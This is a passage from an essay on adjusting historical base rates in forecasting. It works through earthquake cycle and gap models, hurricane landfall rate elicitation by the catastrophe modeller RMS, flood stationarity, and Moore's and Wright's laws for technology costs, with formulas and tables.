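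In February and early March 2020 there was much less reason to expect the trend to reverse outside China, because most countries had done little that could reverse it. A year later, after several waves had risen and fallen, forecasters had good reason to predict less change than any current trend implied.

People may be somewhat better than models at anticipating such turns. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three earlier comparisons, one on influenza and two on COVID-19, in which people tended to predict cases better than models did. In the two COVID-19 studies, the combined human forecast predicted deaths less accurately than the combined model forecast. Counting only self-declared experts made no difference to these results. One plausible explanation is that people can account for a new lockdown or a holiday before it affects the data. This helps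 them predict cases but adds much less to a forecast of deaths, since most of the relevant infections have already happened.

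## Earthquakes said to be overdue

A long time without an influenza pandemic is little reason to expect one soon, because no known pressure builds up in the meantime. But strain does build up on a fault between earthquakes. The plates of the Earth's crust move a few centimetres a year, while friction locks them together where they meet until the fault slips. Someone who calls a fault "overdue" therefore has a physical reason to adjust its base rate upward. Seismologists have published several such adjustments as probabilities, some long enough ago that they can now be checked.

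### A constant chance or a cycle

The simplest baseline assumes that the chance of an earthquake doesn't depend on when the last one struck. If a fault has averaged r large earthquakes a year, the chance of at least one in the next h years is

1 − e^(−rh).

Under the Poisson model, a fault that averages one large earthquake per century has about a 10% chance of one in any decade, whether the last was 5 or 150 years ago.

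In a cycle model, each large earthquake releases the strain and restarts the clock. Let F(t) be the share of intervals between earthquakes that are shorter than t years. After t quiet years, the chance of an earthquake in the next h years is

[F(t + h) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

Suppose the intervals follow a bell curve with an average of 100 years. The chance of an earthquake in the next ten years is then:

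| Years since the last earthquake | Constant chance | Cycle, standard deviation 25 years | Cycle, standard deviation 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 80 | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| 120 | 10% | 46% | 20% |

After 120 quiet years, the right adjustment is 36 percentage points for the regular cycle and only 10 for the irregular one. The physical explanation is the same for both, so a forecaster has to estimate the regularity from past intervals, and most faults have only a few on record.

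The seismologist Harry Reid set out the theory of strain and release after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. In 1910 he speculated that measuring strain might reveal roughly when the next earthquake was due, but he left this out of his 1911 paper on the theory, as Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003) point out in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*. They accept that earthquakes release accumulated strain, but dispute that this makes them regular or makes a fault safe after it has slipped.

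### Parkfield

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals were roughly 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, averaging 21.9. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) argued that the same earthquake kept repeating. The 1934 and 1966 shocks had the same epicentre and magnitude, and a foreshock of magnitude 5.1 came 17 minutes before each. The average interval also seemed to fit the physics. Bakun and Lindh assumed that the fault built up strain equivalent to 2.8 centimetres of slip a year and that each earthquake released 60 centimetres, which takes about 21 years to accumulate.

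The 1934 earthquake had come about a decade too early for this pattern. Bakun and Lindh suggested that an earlier shock nearby had set it off prematurely, and they left it out when they fitted a straight line to the dates. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years on either side, so they expected it before 1993. Their model allowed for early earthquakes but not for late ones. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, their prediction was the first that the US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved.

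The earthquake came in September 2004, almost 17 years after the central date. It struck the expected section of the fault, but the California seismic network CISN says the timing part of the prediction "clearly failed".

In August 1985, someone who knew only the average interval and assumed a constant chance would have put the probability of an earthquake before 1993 at about 29%. If we read the prediction as a 95% probability, as people generally did, the adjustment worsened the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.90. That is only one outcome, but there were also signs at the time that 95% was too confident.

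The main problem with the Parkfield prediction was that it left out the one earthquake whose date didn't fit the line. Fitting the same line to all six dates gives 1983, with a 95% margin of about 17 years on either side instead of 5, so the omission made the record look more than three times as precise as it was. Even the wider range ends in 2000, four years before the earthquake happened in 2004. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) criticises the same omission and adds a second objection, that the prediction's 95% interval included dates before 1985, which were already known to have passed without the earthquake. A one-sided interval would have been more appropriate, and it ended in October 1991.

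The 2004 earthquake isn't good evidence for a cycle either. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) think it reasonably probable that an earthquake fitting the general description would have happened by chance. At a constant rate of one every 21.9 years, the chance of at least one between August 1985 and September 2004 was about 58%.

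### Testing forecasts for the whole Pacific Rim

A single fault produces large earthquakes too rarely to test a theory, but the Pacific Rim as a whole produces enough. In 1979 McCann and colleagues divided most of its plate boundaries into 125 zones and coloured them by their potential for a large earthquake. Red zones had the highest potential. These were "seismic gaps", where a large earthquake had happened before but not for a long time. Orange zones ranked second, and green zones, which had ruptured recently, ranked lowest.

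Kagan and Jackson's *Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (1991) checked the map against more than 40 large earthquakes over the following ten years and rejected the idea that a long quiet period raises the risk. Rong and colleagues repeated the test with about twenty years of data. The table averages their counts from three sets of magnitude estimates.

| Zone | Number of zones | Share with an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more | Such earthquakes per zone | Earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more per zone |
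| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red (highest potential) | 17 | 28% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Orange | 34 | 52% | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Green (lowest potential) | 36 | 44% | 1.13 | 0.37 |

The gaps (red zones) were the quietest of the three types of zone. If they had been one and a half times as likely as the others to have an earthquake, the chance of so few of them having one would have been about 1 in 3,000. The evidence that gaps are safer than other zones is weaker. The differences in the share of zones with an earthquake could be due to chance. The difference in the number of magnitude 7 earthquakes was statistically significant, but that test treats earthquakes as independent, and they tend to come in clusters.

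The map gave only rankings. In 1991 Stuart Nishenko, one of McCann's co-authors, published a version with probabilities. For each zone he estimated the size of its "characteristic" earthquake, the kind that supposedly recurs there, and the chance of one within a given period. Kagan and Jackson tested the forecast after five years in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (1995), and Rong and colleagues tested it after ten. The later test covered 98 zones. Its baseline was a constant-rate model built by smoothing the locations of earthquakes from 1977 to 1988, so it used no data from the test period.

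Nishenko's probabilities added up to 17.5 zones with a qualifying earthquake in ten years. The constant-rate model gave 3.3. The actual number was 5. Two earthquake catalogues agree on the total but not on which zones to count, because their magnitude estimates differ. Sorting the zones by Nishenko's probability shows where the forecast went wrong:

| Nishenko's ten-year probability | Zones | Expected by Nishenko | Expected at a constant rate | Observed |
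| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 10 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 1 or 2 |
| Between 1% and 50% | 56 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 2 or 3 |
| 1% or less | 32 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| **All** | **98** | **17.5** | **3.3** | **5** |

One of the top ten zones was a stretch of the San Andreas fault, almost certainly Parkfield, with a probability of 93%. The constant-rate model gave it 12%. A constant rate based on Parkfield's own history would have given about 37%, so even the simple baseline depends on which earthquakes the forecaster counts.

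If we treat Nishenko's probabilities as adjustments to the constant-rate forecasts, they worsened the average Brier score from 0.05 to 0.11 with one catalogue and to 0.09 with the other. The scale factor was 0.04 or 0.20, far below the break-even point of 1/2. With only five successes, neither figure is precise, but both are positive, so much smaller adjustments in the same direction might have helped.

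The zones that Nishenko rated at 1% or less matter for safety. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) warns that the gap model gives people a false sense of security in places that have recently had an earthquake. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when two very large earthquakes strike close together in space, the second comes most often soon after the first. A forecaster adjusting the constant rate might therefore do better to raise the estimate just after an earthquake, when the gap model would lower it.

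Rong and colleagues suggest several reasons why such a sensible mechanism produced such poor forecasts. Some of the movement between plates happens without earthquakes, small earthquakes release some strain, and distant ones can shift it from place to place. Nishenko may also have underestimated the size of the characteristic earthquakes, in which case they would be rarer than he thought. These explanations are consistent with the theory that strain causes earthquakes, but they make the time to the next one much harder to calculate. The adjustment from 3% to 80% that Nishenko's forecast implied for one zone is only as reliable as that calculation.

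### The reply from defenders

Nishenko and Lynn Sykes objected in 1993 that the original map was meant for earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more. When Rong and colleagues applied that threshold, the red zones still had the fewest earthquakes per zone. They also tried counting earthquakes up to half a magnitude smaller than Nishenko had specified, which raised the number of successful zones to 12 or 13, statistically compatible with the 17.5 he had forecast. But his forecast still did worse than the constant-rate model when the test took account of which zones had the earthquakes.

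Lay and Nishenko (2022) offer a more recent defence in *Updated concepts of seismic gaps and asperities to assess great earthquake hazard*. They note that six earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 or more have struck South America's western plate boundary this century. Each hit a place that seismologists had already designated as a gap and that had last had a very large earthquake 74 to 261 years before.

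The strength of six out of six as evidence depends on how much of the coast counted as a gap. If gaps covered a third of the coast, six earthquakes in random places would all fall in gaps about once in 700 tries. If gaps covered four-fifths, it would happen about a quarter of the time. The count also leaves out gaps that stayed quiet. Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, had already pointed out that many large earthquakes have struck in gaps and many others elsewhere.

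*Including stress relaxation in point-process model for seismic occurrence* (2023) describes a simulated fault on which earthquakes cluster in time, as real ones do, while large ones still tend to occur in gaps. This makes a weaker version of the gap theory plausible, but a simulation can't show how much to raise the forecast for a real fault.

The best test would be to publish forecasts from both kinds of model in advance and score them on the same earthquakes. Rong and colleagues, who include the people who made the constant-rate forecasts for the western Pacific and China, report that those forecasts have passed tests of this kind. There is less evidence on cycle models. In 2012 *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* noted that no cycle models were known to be included in organised forecast tests, and called on supporters and critics to design tests together. Official hazard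 calculations now use more flexible versions, which allow neighbouring faults to affect each other. Jackson and Kagan object that the extra adjustable parameters make these versions harder to prove wrong.

### Japan's two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The choice of model matters a great deal in Japan, where the government publishes the chance of a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off the Pacific coast. The last one came in two parts, in 1944 and 1946. In January 2025 the official chance of another within 30 years was about 80%, and Fortune (2025) quoted an official saying it was rising by about one percent a year. Under a model with a constant earthquake rate, the chance would stay the same from year to year.

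In September 2025 the government replaced the 80% with two ranges, "60–90% or more" and "20–50%". *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, stresses that the figures changed only because the committee of experts revised its methods, not because of any new sign of danger or safety.

The old figure and the higher new one both rely on the harbour at Murotsu, which rises during these earthquakes and sinks between them. In the "time-predictable" model, a bigger earthquake releases more strain, so the wait for the next one is longer. The harbour rose about 1.83 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose about 1.13 metres in 1854, and the next came after 91 years. Both work out at about 80 years per metre. At that rate, the rise of about 1.02 metres in 1946 would put the next earthquake around 2028. The committee's fuller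 calculation, which allows for errors and random variation, gives an average wait of 96 years, or until about 2042.

This close fit rests on two completed intervals. The 1707 figure comes from old records of the harbour's depth, which historians could interpret as a rise of between 1.4 and 2.4 metres. Combined with the 147-year interval, those extremes would put the next earthquake anywhere from about 2009 to 2053. The model also implies that the harbour sinks by about 11 millimetres a year between earthquakes, but modern surveys suggest 5 to 7. At that pace the harbour would take 146 to 204 years to lose the height it gained in 1946. The committee cautions that recent measurements may not represent the whole cycle. Bakun and Lindh had considered the same model for Parkfield and rejected it, because similar amounts of slip there had been followed by waits of 12 and 32 years.

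The lower range uses only the dates of past earthquakes, as the committee does for other trenches. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025), the official revised assessment, also gives results for other choices of past earthquakes. The committee thinks each range below has a 70% chance of containing the right probability, if the model is correct.

| Method and earthquakes used | Chance within 30 years of January 2025 |
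| --- | --- |
| Constant rate | about 20% |
| Dates of all known earthquakes since 684 | 8–20% |
| The same, without 1605 | 1–10% |
| Dates since 1361 (official lower range) | 20–50% |
| The same, without 1605 | 4–30% |
| Dates of the last three | 6–40% |
| Last three, with the harbour data (official higher range) | 60–90% or more |

The estimate depends heavily on whether the 1605 earthquake is included. That earthquake may have started somewhere else, and leaving it out turns two intervals of about 100 years into one of 209 years. The committee considers the two rows that go back to 684 less reliable because early chroniclers probably missed some earthquakes. But even without those rows, adjusting the constant rate for a cycle can lower the estimate, leave it about the same or raise it to more than 90%.

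The committee concluded that scientists can't yet tell which of its two official models is better. It recommends that officials who need to quote a number emphasise the higher one, on the principle of acting when in doubt. That principle may justify building tsunami shelters, but it isn't evidence that the higher forecast is more accurate. Both official ranges fall in the highest of Japan's three risk categories, which starts at 26%. The constant-rate figure of about 20% would fall in the middle one.

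## Hurricane and flood rates in a warming climate

Seismologists disagree about whether a fault becomes more dangerous the longer it goes without an earthquake. There is much less doubt that conditions are changing for weather disasters, because the air and oceans are warming. But it is hard to work out how much the warming changes the frequency of a particular disaster in a particular place.

Risk Management Solutions (RMS) sells catastrophe models, which insurers use to estimate their losses from disasters. A hurricane model simulates thousands of possible storms, estimates the damage each would do, and weights that damage by how often such a storm is expected to strike. Until 2006 RMS took those frequencies from the historical record. NOAA's *North Atlantic Hurricane Basin (1851-2025)* (2026), a table from the US weather and ocean agency, lists 182 hurricanes that struck the continental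 United States from 1900 to 2005, or 1.7 a year. Twelve of them came in 2004 and 2005. In 2006 RMS replaced the long-run rate with a higher one for the next five years.

### A rate from four experts

The Atlantic had been producing more hurricanes since 1995, and scientists disagreed about whether a natural cycle or climate change was responsible. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, RMS's own account by Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, explains that the company therefore turned to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments. In October 2005, RMS brought together the hurricane scientists James Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Thomas Knutson and Mark Saunders and asked them how many hurricanes would form over the next five years, how many would strike the United States and the Caribbean, and how long the active period would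 last.

The experts thought a return to the long-run average was unlikely and expected the high activity to last another 10 to 15 years. They judged that category 1 and 2 hurricanes would probably make landfall in the US about 20% more often than the long-run average, and major hurricanes (categories 3 to 5) about 35% more often.

St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, describes a less orderly meeting. The four scientists gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS averaged them. Elsner's research suggested that storms would shift from Florida towards the Carolinas, and he wanted to discuss this, but the facilitator said there was no time. "We were just winging it," Elsner said later. By 2010 two of the four no longer supported the estimates, though Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

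McAndrew and Reich's combined COVID-19 forecasts widened when the experts disagreed, whereas averaging four rates into one number hid the disagreement from the insurers who used that number.

The new model assumed 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year, 0.9 of them major, according to *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (Pielke, 2009). That is about 24% above NOAA's long-run rate of 1.7. Pielke, a political scientist who later sat on one of RMS's panels, uses a long-run rate of 1.5, which makes the forecast a 40% increase.

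Expected losses rose more than the expected number of landfalls because major hurricanes have caused about 85% of all US hurricane damage. Clark (2009) reports that RMS's estimate of average annual losses rose 40% nationwide and nearly 50% in the Gulf states, Florida and the Southeast. After the rating agency A.M. Best adopted the model for its tests of insurers' finances, the industry needed another $82 billion to pass, according to St. John. RMS's two main competitors, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, published five-year models with similar increases, although AIR told clients its long-run model was more credible.

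### How 2006 to 2010 turned out

Karen Clark, who had founded AIR and later a consultancy, published three reviews of the new models as the seasons passed. Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011) gives the loss figures from the last review, which covered all five years. The table lists these losses beside the landfalls that each rate implied.

| 2006–2010 | Long-run rate | RMS | Actual |
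| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US hurricane landfalls | 8.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Major hurricane landfalls | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Insured losses | $50 billion | $67.2 billion | $15.2 billion |

RMS's adjustment went the wrong way on every line. It added $17 billion to the expected losses, when matching the outcome would have required subtracting $35 billion. But two-thirds of the $52 billion error came from the long-run baseline, so RMS would have made that part of it even without adjusting. RMS did not publish the $67.2 billion total. Clark calculated it by applying the company's percentage increases, which were cut to 25% in 2009, to a long-run average of $10 billion a year.

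Losses are a particularly poor test of a hurricane rate. In Pielke's figures, which adjust past damage for growth in population and wealth, the average year costs $11.3 billion but the median year costs $1.2 billion. Most years therefore fall far below even a perfect forecast of the average, and a single storm can dominate a five-year total. Another $44 billion of insured losses, slightly more than the roughly $40 billion Hurricane Katrina cost insurers, would have brought the outcome closer to RMS's figure than to the long-run average.

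### What five seasons can prove

RMS replied that Clark had misunderstood the model. In a statement to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), the company said the model estimated an annual average that should hold "on average, over many five-year periods", and did not predict the number of landfalls in any single period. Its chief researcher, Robert Muir-Wood, had made a similar point after two quiet seasons, in a comment that Pielke published in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (2007). Pielke responded by asking whether RMS still stood by its forecast of losses 40% above average.

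A short calculation shows how far this defence goes. If hurricanes strike independently at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k hurricanes is

e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Over five years, the expected number of landfalls (λ) is 8.5 at the long-run rate and 10.5 at RMS's rate. The chance of exactly four landfalls is 4.4% at the long-run rate and 1.4% at RMS's, so the outcome favours the long-run rate by about 3.2 to 1. Including the absence of major hurricanes raises this to about 4.7 to 1. Someone who started with 3-to-1 confidence in RMS's panel should have ended up somewhat doubtful of it, but the evidence was too weak to refute it.

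Five seasons will often point to the wrong rate. Nine or fewer landfalls would favour the long-run rate and ten or more would favour RMS's, but the count would favour the wrong rate 40% of the time if RMS's were correct and 35% of the time if the long-run rate were. Someone would need about 70 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.7 to 2.1 with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Real landfalls also vary about a quarter more from year to year than the Poisson distribution implies, which weakens the test further.

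Later seasons illustrate the problem. Each row compares NOAA's count with the same two rates.

| Period | Landfalls | Rate that the count favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2010 | 4 | Long-run rate, 3.2 to 1 |
| 2011–2015 | 4 | Long-run rate, 3.2 to 1 |
| 2016–2020 | 15 | RMS's 2006 rate, 3.2 to 1 |
| 2021–2025 | 9 | Long-run rate, 1.1 to 1 |
| **All 20 years** | **32** | **Long-run rate, 3.4 to 1** |

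If RMS had introduced its rate ten years later, the first five seasons would have seemed to confirm it. The 2026 season added one landfall, by Hurricane Isaias near Destin, Florida. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) lists the storm as a category 2 at landfall. The total is now 33 landfalls in 21 years, or just under 1.6 a year.

EQECAT's David Smith told PropertyCasualty360 that the choice of starting year was critical. US hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010. The starting year also matters for landfalls, and the 16 from 2004 to 2010 favour RMS's rate by 1.8 to 1. But the 2004 and 2005 seasons helped prompt the new forecast, so they can't also be used to test it.

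RMS was right that five quiet seasons were too few to refute its model, but two violent seasons were also too few to justify it. The case for the higher rate therefore had to depend on the science linking a warmer Atlantic to landfalls.

### From a warm ocean to an American coast

The experts were right that the Atlantic would stay active. It produced 7.3 hurricanes a year from 2006 to 2025, by NOAA's count, compared with the long-run average of 5.9 that Clark uses. Satellites now detect storms that earlier observers missed, which may explain some of the difference. The forecast failed mainly because the extra hurricanes did not reach the United States. In 2010, none of the Atlantic's 12 hurricanes made landfall there.

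The data already contained a warning of this. Boissonnade and colleagues acknowledged that the increase in intense storms from 1995 to 2003 had not led to more major landfalls. The United States had 14 hurricane landfalls of all strengths in those nine years, slightly fewer than the long-run rate implies.

Pielke tested whether knowing the number of Atlantic storms in advance would help predict US hurricane landfalls. For each year from 2000 to 2008, he multiplied the actual number of storms by the usual share that strike the United States as hurricanes. This estimate beat the historical average in only five of the nine years. According to *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk*, a 2015 review by RMS's competitor AIR Worldwide, sea temperature explains less than 1% of the variation in US landfalls. Steering winds, which nobody can predict more than a few days ahead, matter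 far more. Warm seas may also cause storms to form farther east, which gives them more room to curve away from the coast.

These results don't rule out an effect of warming on landfalls, which could be real but too small to detect among so few storms, as RMS researchers argued at the time. Pielke thought this made little practical difference, because a change that nobody can detect is not much use to a decision maker. If he meant that such a change can't matter, he went too far, since a 20% increase in major landfalls would cost insurers a great deal and might go unnoticed for decades. But a forecaster who can't detect a change can't tell whether to raise the base rate by 20%, lower it or leave it alone.

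Expert panels did not solve this problem. In 2008 RMS asked seven scientists, including Pielke, to each divide 30 tiddlywinks among 39 forecasting models. Their choices reduced the estimated rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8, which removed about a third of the original increase. Pielke later had a random number generator rank the models and got nearly the same result, so the selection of models had largely determined the outcome before the experts made their choices. RMS had dropped the panels by late 2010 but kept producing short-term forecasts. Moody's, which now sells the RMS models, offers customers both a long-run rate and a rolling five-year forecast.

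AIR chose a smaller adjustment. From 2007 it offered a second model based on all the years since 1900 in which the Atlantic was warmer than average. Its hurricane rate is about 10% higher than the long-run model's. The roughly 50 warm years are a much larger reference class than the last few seasons, and customers can see which years AIR counted.

Adjusting landfall rates for El Niño and La Niña has better support, but the adjustment lasts only a season. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, while La Niña, its cold counterpart, favours them. In Pielke's data, the median year's damage was $6.6 billion under La Niña and $0.4 billion under El Niño. Forecasters can predict these states with some skill less than a year ahead. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports that the agency foresaw that year's very strong El Niño months in advance,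 and the Atlantic produced only one hurricane. RMS needed a five-year forecast, which is well beyond that range.

### Recent years against the whole record

NOAA's counts also allow a comparison that doesn't depend on one company's forecast. Two methods can be used to forecast landfalls in each five-year period from 1951–1955 to 2021–2025, using only earlier years. One takes the average of all earlier five-year periods since 1901. The other repeats the count from the previous five years, as someone might do if they believed recent activity was the new normal.

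Over the 15 periods, the mean squared error was 12.5 for the long-run average and 24.0 for the recent count. Treated as an adjustment to the long-run average, the recent count has a scale factor of 0.02, meaning that when a five-year period departed from the average, almost none of that departure carried over into the next five years.

A forecaster who ran this test at the end of 2005 would have reached a different conclusion. Over the 11 periods up to then, the recent count predicted slightly better than the long-run average, with a mean squared error of 7.5 against 9.1, and the scale factor was 0.65. But that result depended on where the periods began. If each one starts a year earlier, the long-run average predicts clearly better both before and after 2005.

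After 15 hurricane landfalls from 2001 to 2005, RMS forecast 10.5 for the next five years, about 30% of the way from the long-run average to the recent count. The landfall record gave little support for even this partial adjustment, although 15 periods are too few to estimate precisely how large the adjustment should be.

### The dispute over flood records

Engineers who design levees and bridges have usually estimated the size of the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, from a river's record of annual peaks. This method assumes stationarity, which means that the probability of a flood of any given size stays the same over time. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., 2008) argued that, because of climate change, water planners should no longer assume stationarity by default.

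Several hydrologists objected, including Lins and Cohn, Serinaldi and Kilsby, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari. They argued that a model with a trend has more quantities to estimate, which adds uncertainty, so it can forecast worse than a constant rate even if the trend is real.

Suppose a river's annual peak has a standard deviation of σ, and its average changes by β a year. A forecaster has n years of records and wants the average for a year that lies D years after the middle of the record. Using the plain historical average ignores the trend and gives an expected squared error of

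σ²/n + β²D²

Fitting a straight line removes that bias, but the estimated slope has a standard error, s, which grows into a larger error the further ahead the line runs. The expected squared error becomes

σ²/n + s²D²

The fitted trend therefore forecasts better only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. With 50 years of independent records, this requires the river's average to have changed by about half a standard deviation over the period. The table shows the expected squared errors for a forecast 25 years after the record ends, assuming that σ is 1 and the trend continues.

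| True change over the 50-year record | Historical average | Fitted trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Quarter of a standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| One standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Wet and dry years often come in clusters, which makes it easier to mistake a run of wet years for a trend. If each year's flood peak has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous year's, the change needed to justify fitting a trend is about a third larger than if the years were independent.

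This supports the critics, but Milly and colleagues had good reason to worry about small changes. If annual peaks followed a bell curve, raising their average by half a standard deviation would increase the yearly chance of a 1% flood to 3.4%. So a change that more than triples the risk to a levee can be barely large enough to justify fitting a trend. A 50-year record is even less help with the rare floods themselves, since it has a 61% chance of containing no flood as large as the 100-year one.

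Koutsoyiannis and Montanari sensibly proposed testing whether the modeller can predict the change from a known cause. A new dam upstream or a city that has paved over its fields passes easily, and an engineer who ignored either would be making a mistake. An upward trend line through 50 years of peaks does not pass, because the case for adjusting has to rest mainly on evidence from outside the series, as it does when economists choose a data window. Planners can also build a higher levee because underestimating a flood can do so much damage. Pielke calls this a hedge and recommends stating it separately from the historical estimate, so that others can see how much of the final number is caution.

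### Where adjusting for warming is well supported

Heat extremes pass both tests, because warming raises temperatures directly, without depending on storm tracks or river basins, and the change is large compared with ordinary year-to-year variation. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that it was virtually certain that hot extremes had become more frequent since 1950. If a region's summers have warmed by one standard deviation, a summer that used to be a 1-in-100 event now has about a 9% chance each year. Heatwave forecasts based on unadjusted twentieth-century frequencies will therefore be too low in most places.

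The case for raising the rate of heavy rain is also fairly strong, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. The effect on river floods is less clear, because drier soil absorbs more of the rain, a smaller snowpack can mean smaller spring floods, and reservoirs hold water back. The same UN assessment reported low confidence in any worldwide trend in river flood peaks, although peaks had clearly increased in some regions and decreased in others. A planner can therefore have good grounds to raise the design rainfall for a city's storm drains but weaker grounds to raise the flood rate for a large river nearby.

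The number of US hurricane landfalls since 2006 doesn't support a higher landfall rate, but the sea has risen, so storm surge now starts from a higher level. An insurer can raise its estimate of coastal flooding from each hurricane while keeping the long-run rate for landfalls.

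## Technology costs and sudden jumps in technology

The cost records of many technologies show an obvious trend, whereas flood engineers have to pick a small trend out of large yearly swings. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). "No change" would be a poor baseline for a product like that, so forecasters usually start from continued improvement. People who say things are different now argue either that the improvement is about to slow or that the technology is about to jump ahead of its trend.

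### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any steady exponential improvement. If a cost starts at C₀ and falls by a share r each year, then after t years it is

C = C₀ (1 − r)^t.

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, ties cost to experience instead of time. If producers had made X₀ units in total when the cost was C₀, and have now made X, the cost is

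C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−w).

Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, that is a fall of 20%.

Suppose a product costs $100, its cost has fallen 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production has doubled every three years. Its cost has then fallen about 7.2% a year, and someone who looked only at past costs would extend that rate. Their forecast for 12 years from now would match one based on the 20% decline per doubling only if production kept growing at the same pace.

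| Total production from now on | Wright's law | Moore's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 2 years | $26 | $41 |
| Doubles every 3 years, as before | $41 | $41 |
| Doubles every 6 years | $64 | $41 |

News of a large subsidy is therefore a reason to adjust a Moore's law forecast. But a Wright's law forecast may already include the subsidy's effect through the production figures, in which case adjusting again would repeat the mistake of the grocery planners who corrected for discounts already included in their software's forecasts.

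Forecasters using Wright's law also face a reference class problem, because they must choose whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, finds that defensible choices can lead to very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built 10 gigawatts of electrolysers, including 1 gigawatt of one design, and then add 10 gigawatts of that design. If only that design's own production lowers its cost, the relevant total has grown elevenfold and a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 54%. If production of any design lowers the cost, the relevant total has doubled and the cost falls by 20%.

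### How well the trends forecast

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For every possible starting date, they fitted each rule to the earlier data only and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production alone made worse short-term forecasts. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it.

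The two laws nearly tied because total production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and when it does, the laws become the same. The test also favored Wright's law somewhat, because it predicted cost from a given level of production, which a real forecaster would have to predict too. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws.

Farmer and Lafond used an even simpler method, which takes the latest cost and applies the average yearly change from recent years. Working from only six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. They also worked out how large the errors should be. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, m the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead. If each year's shock is independent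 of the last, the expected squared error in the logarithm is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, a problem flood engineers also face.

For solar modules, K is 0.15 and there were 33 past changes, so a forecast from 2013 to 2030 has an expected squared error of about 0.58. A year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 1.07. With a trend of 10% a year, the median forecast for 2030 is then about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The baseline therefore already allowed for a sceptic's concern in 2013 that the trend might stop.

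Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. Some of the technologies went through structural breaks, but these weren't large or common enough to justify discarding the older data. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was a little slower than the trend implied.

These results probably make trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster in 1975 could not have used the whole record to decide which technologies to drop. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972. Those series ended just before the oil shocks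 of the 1970s, when the cost of making many chemicals rose sharply. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various parts of the data made little difference, but that can't show how accurate the method would have been in years the data don't cover.

### Experts against trends in energy costs

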